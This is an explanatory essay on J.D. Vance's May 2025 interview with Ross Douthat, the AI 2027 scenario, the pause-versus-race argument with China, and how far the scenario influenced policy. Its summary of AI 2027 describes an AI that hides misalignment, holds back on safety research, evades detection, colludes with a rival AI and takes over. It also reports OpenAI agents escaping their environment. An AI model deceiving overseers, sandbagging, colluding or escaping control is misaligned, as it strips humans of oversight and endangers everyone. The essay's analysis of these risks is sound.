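# J.D. Vance's May 2025 interview on AI 2027, pausing AI and the race with China

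## AI 2027 and Vance's position on AI before the interview

In May 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario that in one of its two versions ends with AI killing almost everyone. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI, meaning temporarily stop the development of more capable systems, if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. People still cite the exchange because it put a sitting Vice President on record as having read a detailed warning about AI and as unsure whether his government could act on it, for a reason that *AI 2027* had included in its plot.

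### Who wrote the scenario, and how

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might progress from the unreliable assistants of 2025 to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It came out on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked on the governance team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He then founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel to his shorter 2021 forecast, as his co-author Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Alexander, a well-known blogger, turned the team's material into a readable story. The other three authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded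 a policy group in Washington; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student.

The team started from the present day and wrote what they thought would happen one period at a time. They threw the result away and started over many times. The final draft drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games of the kind that militaries use) and comments from more than 100 people. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they aimed for the most plausible story they could tell at that level of detail. He acknowledged that a specific forecast is less likely to come true than a vague one.

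The title of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* also misled some readers about the dates. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the web version explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo was already leaning towards 2028 six weeks after publication.

### Automated research and the race with China

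The plot follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and a fictional Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that is good at AI research, because each improved model can help build the next one faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this speedup with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, the company finds as many improvements to its training methods in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. They attribute about half of AI progress to better methods and the rest to growing computing power.

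In the story the multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. Two months later a model named Agent-3 can program better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. The multiplier only rises to 4, because research also depends on judgment about which experiments to run and on the computing power to run them. Later models acquire that judgment, and by September 2027 Agent-4 raises the multiplier to about 50, which is roughly a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. In the faster version of the story, superintelligence follows in December. AI 2027 is more confident in its forecasts up to the end of 2026, which largely extend existing trends, than in those for 2027, when it says events might move up to five times faster or slower.

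In AI 2027, China enters the race late. Its leaders pool the country's AI research around DeepCent in mid-2026, but China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power and its models are about six months behind. To catch up, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model, in February 2027. They use an insider's administrator credentials to copy the file in pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

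The theft shortens the American lead, but DeepCent stays behind because it must run the stolen model on fewer and worse chips. In August 2027 China is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 compared with OpenBrain's 25. Chinese diplomats ask whether the Americans would consider an arms control treaty, without success. American officials have considered one too, but would rather widen their lead.

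### The split, and what two months buy

The story branches after OpenBrain's safety researchers gather evidence in September 2027 that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its developers intended. Training had rewarded success at hard tasks but could check honesty in only a few areas, so the model learned to succeed and to appear honest. The evidence is suggestive at best. Agent-4 does better on some safety research when researchers add random noise to its internal activity, as if it had been holding back on purpose, and probes of that activity keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover.

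The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to an older model until they understand what is going on. They fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The objection is that the American lead is still only two months, so "a unilateral pause in capabilities progress could hand the AI lead to China." A pause is unilateral if one country stops alone and mutual if its rivals also stop. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the New York Times, and European governments, India, Israel, Russia and China demand a pause. A committee of company leaders and government officials makes the decision, and each ending begins with a vote of six to four.

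In the race ending, the committee votes to carry on. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself. China, three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' warnings about misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that there is no reason to stop while winning, and he agrees. American and Chinese AI systems later use a sham peace treaty to hide a deal of their own, and in 2030 the resulting system releases biological weapons that kill nearly all humans.

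In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying and get it shut down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English, but its multiplier is only 20, compared with Agent-4's 70. By December 2027 China's models have roughly caught up with America's. The United States stays ahead through computing power. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to move most of the computing power of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain. That raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

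None of this depends on an agreement with China. Diplomats discuss a mutual pause that December, and engineers on both sides have worked on ways to verify that the other country is keeping its word. For instance, inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off, or tamper-resistant devices could report what the chips are doing. But neither government trusts these methods enough or wants to be seen giving in, so they don't agree to a pause. The two countries get a treaty only in July 2028, when their superintelligent systems negotiate one.

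The slowdown is also short, with superintelligence arriving in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. Some safety researchers beg for more time but do not get it, because DeepCent is close behind. AI 2027 therefore shows a country that uses a small lead for a few months of repair work and makes up the lost time with computing power, rather than one that stops and waits. This works because the repair succeeds, and Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that this ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions.

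### The Vice President's part, and the authors' disclaimer

AI 2027 names no politicians, but its story runs through the presidential term that began in January 2025, when Vance became Vice President. In the slowdown ending, the Vice President runs for President in 2028. Because the public mostly wants AI to stop, he says little about the administration's record of pushing AI forward and campaigns on having prevented OpenBrain from creating a dangerous superintelligence. He trails badly in March, but by September the treaty with China has helped to put him five points ahead. When voters at town halls ask who controls the AI systems, he speaks vaguely of a committee of experts. His opponent wants Congress in charge, and he replies that Congress would be too slow. He wins easily in November.

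AI 2027 calls its scenario a forecast and "not a recommendation or exhortation", to keep readers in positions like Vance's from taking it as advice. It rejects many of the choices that people make in both endings, but it does endorse slowing down over racing at the point where the endings split.

### Vance in Paris, February 2025

Two months before AI 2027 appeared, Vance set out the administration's view at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of more than 1,000 heads of state, executives and campaigners. It was his first speech abroad as Vice President. He said he had not come to discuss AI safety, the subject of the first summit in the series in 2023. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) summarized his position as putting innovation ahead of both regulation and international accords.

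Vance compared AI to the steam engine, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and promised to cut red tape, according to the Associated Press's *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). He told European governments that regulating American technology companies more tightly would be a terrible mistake for both Europe and the United States, according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. He also declined to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025). R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech for rejecting the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should restrict a technology before anyone has proved it harmful.

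Vance also said that the United States led in AI and that the administration planned to keep it that way. Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* quotes him saying that the country had the advanced chip designs, the algorithms and the applications. According to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he added that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and that the administration would block such efforts. *AI 2027* gives much the same picture, with the United States ahead and hostile governments trying to steal its technology.

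Vance and AI 2027 differed on what AI would do to workers. In Paris, Vance said AI would "never replace human beings" but would make them more productive, more prosperous and freer. In the scenario, AI upends the market for junior programmers by late 2026 and later takes most people's jobs in both endings. They differed more deeply on the danger AI posed. Vance's worries in Paris were about what people might do, whether European regulators or foreign adversaries. Kokotajlo and colleagues also worry about foreign adversaries, but their scenario centers on an AI system that its makers cannot trust.

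### Two events in May 2025

The Catholic Church took up the subject first. Cardinals elected Leo XIV, the first pope from the United States, on 8 May. Two days later, in his first formal address to them, he said he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* dealt with the condition of workers in the first great industrial revolution. (An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from the Pope and one of the most authoritative papal documents.) Leo said the Church now faced another industrial revolution, and developments in AI that posed "new challenges for the defense of human dignity, justice and labor", in the translation given by USCCB's *Pope Leo* (2025), a report on the American bishops' conference website. He placed AI within the Church's tradition of teaching about work and justice, a quite different subject from superintelligence.

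On 15 May, the New York Times published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Douthat's conversation with Kokotajlo for the podcast "Interesting Times". Douthat pressed him on why any government would let the scenario happen, and Kokotajlo pointed to the arms race. He asked Douthat to imagine being President while the country is competing with China. Superintelligent advisers present excellent evidence that they can transform the economy in one year if the government removes the rules, and in ten if it does not. Kokotajlo expected the President to be very sympathetic to that argument.

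Kokotajlo then considered what would happen if both countries had superintelligence, but the United States kept its own locked up while China used its in factories and the armed forces. He thought that after a year or so China would dominate the United States completely. Chinese products would be cheaper and better, Chinese drones could defeat the American military, and China might even be able to shoot down American nuclear missiles. Douthat compared the result to the darkest days of the Cold War, with each side afraid of a first strike.

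Kokotajlo was comparing two countries that already have superintelligence and differ in how freely they use it, so his comparison is not an argument against pausing before anyone has built it. The comparison also depends on the systems serving the country that owns them, and he spent much of the interview explaining why they might not. He broke off at this point to say that the scenario was a forecast, not a recommendation, and that such a course of events would be "quite bad for humanity".

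Kokotajlo expected the US government to take AI seriously before superintelligence arrived, with the executive branch moving fastest to get some control over the companies. He said the default outcome would be something like an oligarchy, though Congress and the public could in principle oversee AI as they oversee the army. Douthat doubted that politicians would act in time, because political systems rarely regulate against a danger that nobody has yet lived through. Kokotajlo agreed and said this was part of what made the situation so frightening, because by the time the problem has happened, it is too late to respond.

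Vance, who is Catholic, was in Rome a few days later for Pope Leo's inauguration. According to the transcript in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: JD Vance On His Faith*, he spoke with Douthat the day after the ceremony, having just met the Pope. The episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), came out on 21 May and runs for an hour and six minutes. Most of it concerns faith, immigration and trade, but it also covers AI.

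## What Vance said, and how far his argument about China holds

Vance offered Douthat the interview while leading the American delegation to Pope Leo's inaugural Mass. They spoke in the US Embassy to the Holy See on 19 May. CNA's *JD Vance explains how his Catholic faith informs his political views* (2025) dates Vance's private audience with Leo to the same day. AI came up near the end and took up a small part of the episode. The written excerpt Douthat published separately was entirely about immigration.

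Douthat brought up AI through the Pope's choice of name. He called Vance the administration's point person on AI and asked how likely a profound economic revolution was while Trump and Vance were in office, and how much Vance worried about the downsides. Douthat mentioned that the podcast's last guest had prophesied "imminent AI-driven doom", but said he was also thinking of smaller harms, such as how people would respond to a sense of their own obsolescence.

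### Jobs, chatbots and cybersecurity

Vance started with jobs, saying that new technology disrupts some of them but more often makes workers more productive. He gave the example of bank tellers. In the 1970s people predicted that cash machines would put hundreds of thousands of tellers out of work, but by his account there are more tellers today than when the machines arrived, doing different work for decent pay. He expected something similar for truck drivers, who would spend less time watching the highway and more on the last miles of a delivery, with more sleep and higher wages. Douthat remarked that this was "a relatively slow pace of change" compared with other people's predictions, and Vance accepted the description.

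The truck example is weak. The blogger thezvi objected in *AI #117* that companies with self-driving trucks would employ fewer drivers unless regulators required one in every cab. Kokotajlo had raised a more general problem in his own interview with Douthat, four days before Vance's: workers displaced by machines in the past could move into new jobs, but an AI that matched people at everything could do the new jobs too.

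Vance's forecast is also hard to reconcile with AI 2027, which he had read. In its July 2027 chapter, OpenBrain releases a cheap model that is better than the company's typical employee. Companies nearly stop hiring new programmers, and startups promise to "disrupt" almost every white-collar profession. Vance did not say which part of this he thought was wrong. He may have believed that AI would become very capable but that businesses would take years to put it to use. Douthat leaned toward that view. He would have bet on five to ten years between a superintelligence designing robot plumbers and large numbers of factories building them.

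Vance worried about "pretty much everything noneconomic", and above all about how people treat one another. He thought technology had made it harder for young men and women to talk to each other, so that they were not dating, marrying or starting families, and that AI could make this much worse. He said he had talked to the Pope that day about the dating trend but did not want to go into detail. He also worried that huge numbers of teenagers were turning to chatbots that did not have their welfare in mind. He thought even a more benign chatbot could put them off human company, because it gives them "a dopamine rush" and, unlike other people, has no wants or needs of its own. AI 2027 mentions AI companionship in passing. In its story, 10% of Americans, most of them young, consider an AI a close friend by July 2027.

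Vance then said people could wake up "very soon" in a world without cybersecurity, where bank accounts were no longer safe and AI-driven trouble in space had crippled communications. American officials in AI 2027 have a similar fear. In August 2027, they wonder whether a six-month lead in AI would let one country use cyberwarfare to leave another "blind and defenseless."

All of these dangers could come from AI that does what its owner wants. A company could build a chatbot to keep teenagers hooked, and a hostile government could order its AI to attack banks and satellites. Vance did not mention misalignment, the danger at the center of AI 2027.

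### The paper and the pause

Vance then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He added that he had not listened to the podcast, and Douthat told him that the paper would have given him the gist. Vance did not name the paper or its author, but he almost certainly meant AI 2027, because Douthat's previous guest was Kokotajlo. He did not say how closely he had read it or whether it had convinced him.

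Douthat raised the idea of a pause. He set aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario", named after the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, and asked whether the US government could take a pause in a milder case, where AI seemed to be getting out of control in some way. He brought up the arms race himself as he finished the question. In the edited wording that thezvi reproduces, Vance answered, "I don't know. That's a good question." He gave China as his reason. If the United States paused, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Americans might then find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

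Vance therefore neither ruled out a pause nor promised one. Douthat had asked whether the government is capable of pausing AI, which depends partly on whether it has the legal power to stop companies and whether officials would recognize the danger in time. Vance discussed neither and instead asked whether stopping would be wise, given what China might do.

Officials in AI 2027 face almost the same choice. In August 2027, American diplomats ask whether the United States and China could halt research together if someone found evidence of AI systems going rogue. They reason that large data centers are easy to detect and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point. But the White House believes it must keep developing more capable AI or "catastrophically lose to China", as Kokotajlo and colleagues put it. Vance expressed the same fear but did not mention a joint halt.

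### What the argument assumes

Vance's worry is a good reason against pausing only if a pause by the United States alone would give China the lead, and if that lead would be worse than whatever the United States risks by racing.

Whether a pause would give China the lead depends on how long it lasts. A country's lead is the time its rival needs to reach its current position, so a pause shorter than the lead shrinks it without ending it. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on China, put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the American ones. With a lead of six months, the United States could stop for three and still be ahead. An open-ended pause would eventually end any lead, and a theft like the one in AI 2027 could end it at once.

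The other assumption is about what China would do with the lead. Enslavement is the extreme version. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, described a milder one on a Carnegie Endowment podcast with Christopher Chivvis. He worried that if China dominated AI worldwide, its models would carry the Communist Party's values into other societies. That would be a serious loss, but a government might reasonably risk it to avoid losing control of AI altogether. Enslavement requires a lead that nobody could ever reverse. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, many American policymakers and think tanks see the race as winner-take-all, won by whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board.

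Vance's views on jobs are hard to reconcile with his views on China. If AI changes the world about as fast as the cash machine did, American companies would lose some sales by falling a few months behind, and the government would have years to catch up. A country could use a short lead to enslave others only if AI were advancing extremely fast. Vance could still hold both views if he expected armies and spy agencies to adopt AI much faster than trucking companies, but he did not say so.

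### A worked example

Some made-up numbers show how much depends on each assumption. They are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose the American government scores the four possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better for the United States:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 4 | 0 |
| **US races** | 3 | 1 |

The best outcome is that both countries pause, and the worst is that the United States pauses alone. Let *p* be the probability that China pauses. On average, pausing is worth 4*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Pausing is better when 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, or when *p* is above 1/2. If the government thinks there is a 60% chance that China will pause, pausing scores 2.4 and racing 2.2. At 40%, pausing scores 1.6 and racing 1.8, so racing is better.

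With these scores, Vance's uncertainty is reasonable, because the right choice depends on what China will do. Someone who thinks the odds are close to even should find the decision hard.

Someone who believes that the first country to reach AGI wins everything might raise the score for racing alone from 3 to 5. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. That is always one point more than pausing, so racing is the better choice even if China is certain to pause. Vance would then have no reason to ask what China will do, because the answer could not change the decision. If he meant his question seriously, he must have thought that a pause by both countries might be better than an American victory.

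A secure lead has the opposite effect. If the United States is far enough ahead to stop for a while and start again before China catches up, the score for pausing alone rises from 0 to 1. With the score for racing alone back at 3, pausing is worth 1 + 3*p* and racing 1 + 2*p*. Pausing is better at any probability above zero, and the two are equal at zero. The government no longer needs to trust China, because if it pauses and China races, it does no worse than if both had raced.

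### What verification changes

So far the example has treated China's choice as independent of America's, but China is unlikely to stop while the United States races ahead. If it never would, American racing always leads to both countries racing, which is worth 1. With the original scores, pausing is worth 4*p*, where *p* is now the probability that China follows an American pause. The United States should pause if that probability is above 1/4, half the earlier threshold. It also no longer matters whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5, because the United States never races alone.

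Verification would strengthen this link. If each government could see whether the other had stopped, and could quickly start again if the other had not, the realistic options would be a joint pause worth 4 and a race worth 1. The United States would have to trust its own ability to catch cheating before it lost much ground, but it would not have to trust China's intentions.

More recent proposals build on this idea. A report that Axios' *First look* (2026) described in July 2026 called for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a similar plan for companies, in which the leading laboratories in several countries would stop together, subject to effective verification. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind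 its competitors without making the world much safer. Both proposals start from Vance's worry about stopping alone and are meant to address it, but they would succeed only if the verification worked.

### The danger the example leaves out

The scores above are based on the assumption that a country that wins the race controls the AI it has built. AI 2027 denies this, and in its "race" ending neither government gains anything.

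To account for this in the example, take the version least favorable to pausing, in which racing alone is worth 5. Suppose that whenever the United States races, there is a one in four chance that people lose control of AI, and score that outcome 0, the same as pausing alone. Racing is now worth three-quarters of 1 + 4*p*, or 0.75 + 3*p*. Pausing is still worth 4*p*, so it is the better choice once *p* is above 3/4. If the chance of losing control is one in two, the threshold drops to 1/4. Pausing, which was never the better choice without this risk, becomes better at fairly modest levels of trust in China. A score of 0 is also generous to racing, since nearly everyone dies in the race ending of AI 2027.

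By 2026, the danger had begun to appear in practice. In a blog post that September, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) also reported that OpenAI's agents had recently escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development in response.

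But none of this makes it safe for the United States to pause alone. If China carried on and lost control of its AI, Americans would suffer along with everyone else, even if they had paused. When Vance pictures Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI, he assumes that the Chinese government would still control it. If it might lose control, China has its own reasons to stop, and a joint pause becomes more valuable and easier to imagine. Vance's argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pause by the United States alone than against a short pause or one that China joins.

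### The appeal to the Pope

Vance then talked about the Catholic Church rather than about negotiating with China. He said that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership, at least full-scale moral leadership", on the changes that AI would bring, but that the Church was. He said the Church was very good at this sort of thing and in many ways was built for it. In his view, providing that leadership would be among the most profound and positive things Pope Leo could do, for the world as well as for Catholics. He said one of his prayers for the new papacy was that Leo would see both the challenge and the opportunity.

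Vance hoped that the Pope would lead, but he proposed no particular policy. He did not ask Leo to broker a pause, approach the Chinese government or say when AI development should stop. He spoke of moral leadership "in the wake of" the changes, which suggests he was thinking more about helping people live with AI than about deciding whether to build it. That would fit the one related subject he said he had discussed with the Pope, the isolation of young people.

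Earlier in the interview, Vance had rejected the idea that religion and politics are separate matters, but he said that simply doing whatever the Pope told him would violate the Constitution, as CNA reported. In his view, a Catholic politician should make his own judgment, "informed very much by the church's teachings". Douthat suggested that when a pope objects to a policy, a politician should treat it as a warning that he is in a zone of temptation, and perhaps take 10% more moral care. He gave the example of the Iraq War, which the Vatican had opposed. Vance thought the suggestion was fair.

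By that standard, a papal warning about the AI race would oblige Vance to think harder about racing, but not to stop. It might also make a pause easier to defend to American voters. But he would still not know whether China had paused too, and that uncertainty was the reason he had given for his doubt.

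## Reactions in 2025 and the evidence of influence on policy

Most news coverage of the interview had little or nothing about AI. Catholic News Agency (2025) wrote at length about how Vance reconciles his faith with the administration's immigration policy, and included one short passage on AI, about his hope that the Church would offer moral leadership. The story did not mention AI 2027, a pause or China. The Nightly, an Australian news site, republished Douthat's written excerpt on deportations and the courts, which did not cover AI. In it, Vance accused some judges of trying to overturn the will of the people and called the Chief Justice's view of the courts' role "profoundly wrong". Those remarks were bigger news than his "I don't know" about AI. The financial news site Benzinga covered the AI discussion five days after the episode came out, with a headline about enslavement to Chinese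 AI.

### How people who follow AI read the exchange

Bloggers and forum users paid much closer attention. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, wrote about the interview the day after it came out and was pleasantly surprised. He thought Vance sounded like he was giving his real opinions when he talked about AI, but not in the first half of the conversation.

Mowshowitz accepted that pausing alone is a lot to ask of a government that believes the stakes are high and the race is close. He thought the United States could either build a lead large enough to give some of it up, as it does in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, or get China to pause too. He took Vance to be open to a joint pause and summed up Vance's position as "I'd do it if it was needed and China did it too". He called that an acceptable "opening bid" as long as the United States was willing to ask.

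That summary is generous, since Vance had made no such promise. It is better read as a guess about what he might agree to if pressed.

Mowshowitz dismissed Vance's bank teller example as a "zombie argument", meaning one that people keep repeating however often it is refuted. But he agreed with Vance that the economic worries were secondary, because a government could redistribute income or, if necessary, create jobs that produce nothing.

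Patrick McKenzie, who writes about software and finance, was more interested that Vance had read the scenario at all. He called it "another win for the essay meta", using the gaming term for the strategy that currently works best. He argued that senior politicians and their staff will read something about AI regardless, so people who know the subject should prefer that they read a serious essay rather than an average news explainer. Mowshowitz added that *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay about superintelligence and the race with China, had reached Ivanka Trump.

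Vance's remark supports McKenzie's point well because that point is only about what politicians read. A writer who wants to change policy also has to care about what politicians take away from their reading, and readers of AI 2027 disagreed sharply about that.

### Did the race plot backfire?

In August 2025 a blogger called SE Gyges published a long critique of AI 2027. On the forum LessWrong, a user writing as S.K. reposted it with rebuttals. Gyges answered them in the discussion, *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, and cited Vance as evidence that the scenario had failed.

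Gyges argued that most people read AI 2027 as a cautionary tale about competition with China, and cited Vance's answer about the pause as an example. In Gyges's view, if its authors wanted officials like Vance to take a pause seriously, rather than see it as something that might harm America in an arms race, they had "failed completely". Gyges suggested that Alexander's rewrite might be the reason, because it filled the story with techno-thriller material that obscured the safety argument. Chinese AI is also always misaligned in the story, while American AI at least has a chance of being safe, so a reader could easily conclude that making AI safe and beating China are the same project.

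Gyges made this complaint without supporting a pause. In another essay, Gyges rejected the case for a long ban and described AI as roughly a normal science, dangerous in the same way as physics and biology, but perhaps more so. Gyges still thought governments should avoid arms races at all costs, and listed ways to do it, such as nationalizing the companies or developing AI through an international consortium.

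S.K. replied that in AI 2027, who builds superintelligence first matters much less than whether it is aligned. If China slowed down and aligned its AI while the United States raced ahead and built a misaligned one, the American system might destroy the world or make a deal that handed the world to the Chinese Communist Party. S.K. called the news that Vance had read the scenario a "semi-success" that might turn out worse than a failure.

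Another commenter thought Gyges was being uncharitable. The commenter argued that American policymakers had been preoccupied with competition with China for over a decade and responded to any new technology by default with the view that the United States had to win. AI 2027 had not created that attitude, the commenter said, and given how common it was, it was a big accomplishment that Vance had not dismissed a pause and had raised a reasonable question about it. Gyges replied that if policymakers are offered a choice between pausing and beating China, the pause loses "100 times out of 100", and that anyone who wanted to inoculate officials against regulation would present the choice in exactly that way.

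Gyges is right that the race takes up much of the story. AI 2027 also offers little to readers who share Vance's worry and want to know how to get China to stop, since its negotiations achieve nothing until superintelligent systems take them over. But the interview does not show that Vance got his worry from AI 2027. Two months before the scenario appeared, he had promised to keep America's lead in AI, and in the interview Douthat mentioned the arms race before Vance answered. If Vance concluded from AI 2027 that a pause would let China win, he misread it, because the United States stays ahead in the slowdown ending.

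The commenter is right that the race came first. Gyges's own essay supports this, since Gyges noted there that *Situational Awareness*, a well-received paper, had already centered on competition with China. However, the commenter also credited Vance with "some genuine understanding" of the danger that people could lose control of AI. The interview contains little sign of that, since Douthat was the one who raised the possibility.

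The claim that pausing always means losing the race is plausible if the United States pauses alone, but much less plausible if China pauses too.

### What the scenario's authors said

Kokotajlo commented on Gyges's critique in a LessWrong discussion, *AGI probably not 2027*, before Gyges brought up Vance. He praised Gyges for reading the whole scenario carefully but disagreed with most of the objections.

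In the same discussion, a reader complained that AI 2027 was "weirdly flattering to Trump and JD Vance". Kokotajlo answered that many people wrongly thought it depicted competent government. He said the authors had meant to show a bumbling administration captured and pushed around by corporate lobbyists and chief executives, to a large extent even in the slowdown ending, and he apologized that this had not come through. Vance could easily have missed this criticism too, because the Vice President wins the presidency in the slowdown ending.

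Kokotajlo was also uneasy about the slowdown ending as an example to follow. In an interview recorded in September 2025, he told Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that stopping at the last minute to fix alignment was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. He thereby conceded part of Gyges's case, since AI 2027 described a disaster and a narrow escape but gave officials no plan that its authors would have recommended.

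*AI 2040: Plan A*, the follow-up to *AI 2027*, is a proposal rather than a prediction. Kokotajlo discussed it with Rodriguez and Cox (2026). According to Lawfare, it describes the United States and China being extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race.

### Who else read it

Influence on policy can mean that officials read a work, repeat its ideas, or make a different decision because of it. Each needs more evidence than the one before, and Vance's remark is firm evidence only that he read AI 2027.

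The scenario reached a large audience. On a page for potential donors, the AI Futures Project counted about a million visitors to the website and about 35 tabletop exercises, which it offers to AI companies and policymakers. It also listed people who had reacted positively, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, neither of whom works for the US government. A group raising money has good reason to mention its most impressive readers, so the shortage of officials on the list suggests that few reacted positively, although some may have preferred to stay anonymous.

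The exception is Dean Ball, a policy analyst who, according to the project, liked the scenario despite holding different views. Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out, and helped to draft the administration's AI Action Plan. AI 2027 is therefore more likely to have influenced policy through him than through Vance's interview. But Ball already knew Kokotajlo's thinking. The two had co-written a Time article in October 2024 calling on AI companies to be more transparent, so anything they agreed on in 2025 may not have come from AI 2027.

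A copy of Wikipedia's article *AI Futures Project* describes Vance as having "referenced its warnings in conversations about international AI coordination", but he named none of those warnings in the interview with Douthat.

### Did Vance repeat its ideas?

If Vance had used an idea distinctive to AI 2027, or had started making an argument only after reading it, that would be good evidence that he had absorbed the scenario's ideas. His argument about China was neither distinctive to AI 2027 nor new to him. In *Emergency blog post*, Miles Brundage listed American leadership in AI among the expected themes of Vance's February speech in Paris. By then, anyone following AI policy knew the administration's position.

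Vance's fear about cybersecurity is more likely to have come from AI 2027. Alexander predicted in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that people would fear AI hacking before AI bioterrorism, partly because AI was improving especially quickly at writing code. Six weeks after the scenario came out, Vance raised hacking unprompted with Douthat and immediately afterward said he had read the paper. He may well have connected the two. But many security experts were giving the same warning, and Vance didn't mention what AI 2027 adds to it, that an AI system might use its hacking skills for its own purposes.

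Vance again left out the risk of AI escaping control that summer. In early August, the journalist Leighton Woodhouse compared the White House's optimism about AI to politicians' past promises about free trade. Vance replied on X that trade and immigration had destroyed far more jobs than automation, and that fear of mass unemployment from AI distracted people from this. He wrote that there were "a lot of risks with AI", and NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone’s Job* (2025) gives his list: a surveillance state, theft, fraud, intrusions on privacy and political censorship. All of these involve people using AI to harm other people. The list ends with "etc.", and a post about jobs is not a full account of what worries him, so the omission does not prove that he had forgotten or rejected the idea of AI escaping control. But his forecast for jobs was the same in February,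 May and August, which shows that reading AI 2027 had not changed what he said about work.

### Did it change a decision?

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, two months after the interview. As Goldman reported in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan was 28 pages long and made more than 90 recommendations. It called for looser federal and state regulation, more data centers and more energy to power them. It also proposed exporting American technology to approved countries while limiting China's access. The plan did not propose a pause or an agreement with China to slow down.

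The organizers called the launch event "Winning the AI Race". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, opened it by saying that "the consequences of losing the race are unthinkable." Vance told the audience that the United States had the best hardware and software but could not become complacent, and that if the country regulated itself to death, it should blame its own leaders. According to the plan's introduction, quoted by NTD, winning would bring "a new golden age of human flourishing". Anyone who had taken seriously the scenario's warning about winning the race with a misaligned AI would have qualified that claim.

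The timing is also evidence against the scenario having shaped the plan. Trump commissioned the plan after taking office in January, months before AI 2027 appeared, and it follows the position Vance had set out in Paris. The Biden administration had already imposed controls on chip exports in 2022, so the plan's aim of limiting China's access to advanced technology need not have come from the scenario, in which computing power keeps America ahead.

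The plan does overlap with AI 2027 in one important way. It recommended government research into how AI systems work internally and how to keep them under control, and it recommended that federal experts test the most advanced models for national security risks. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team uses the same kinds of research to catch Agent-4. Ball may have had the scenario in mind when he worked on the plan. But AI researchers had been asking for this work for years, and the government had invited suggestions from the public before AI 2027 came out. Vance's remark to Douthat doesn't show that the scenario influenced these recommendations. Showing that would require an earlier draft without them, or an official who credited the scenario for them.

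## What happened in 2026 to the pause, the race and the appeal to the Pope

In 2026 the American government twice limited who could use finished advanced AI models, without waiting for China to do the same. Douthat had asked about a larger step, whether the government could stop companies from developing new ones.

### Mythos and the April call

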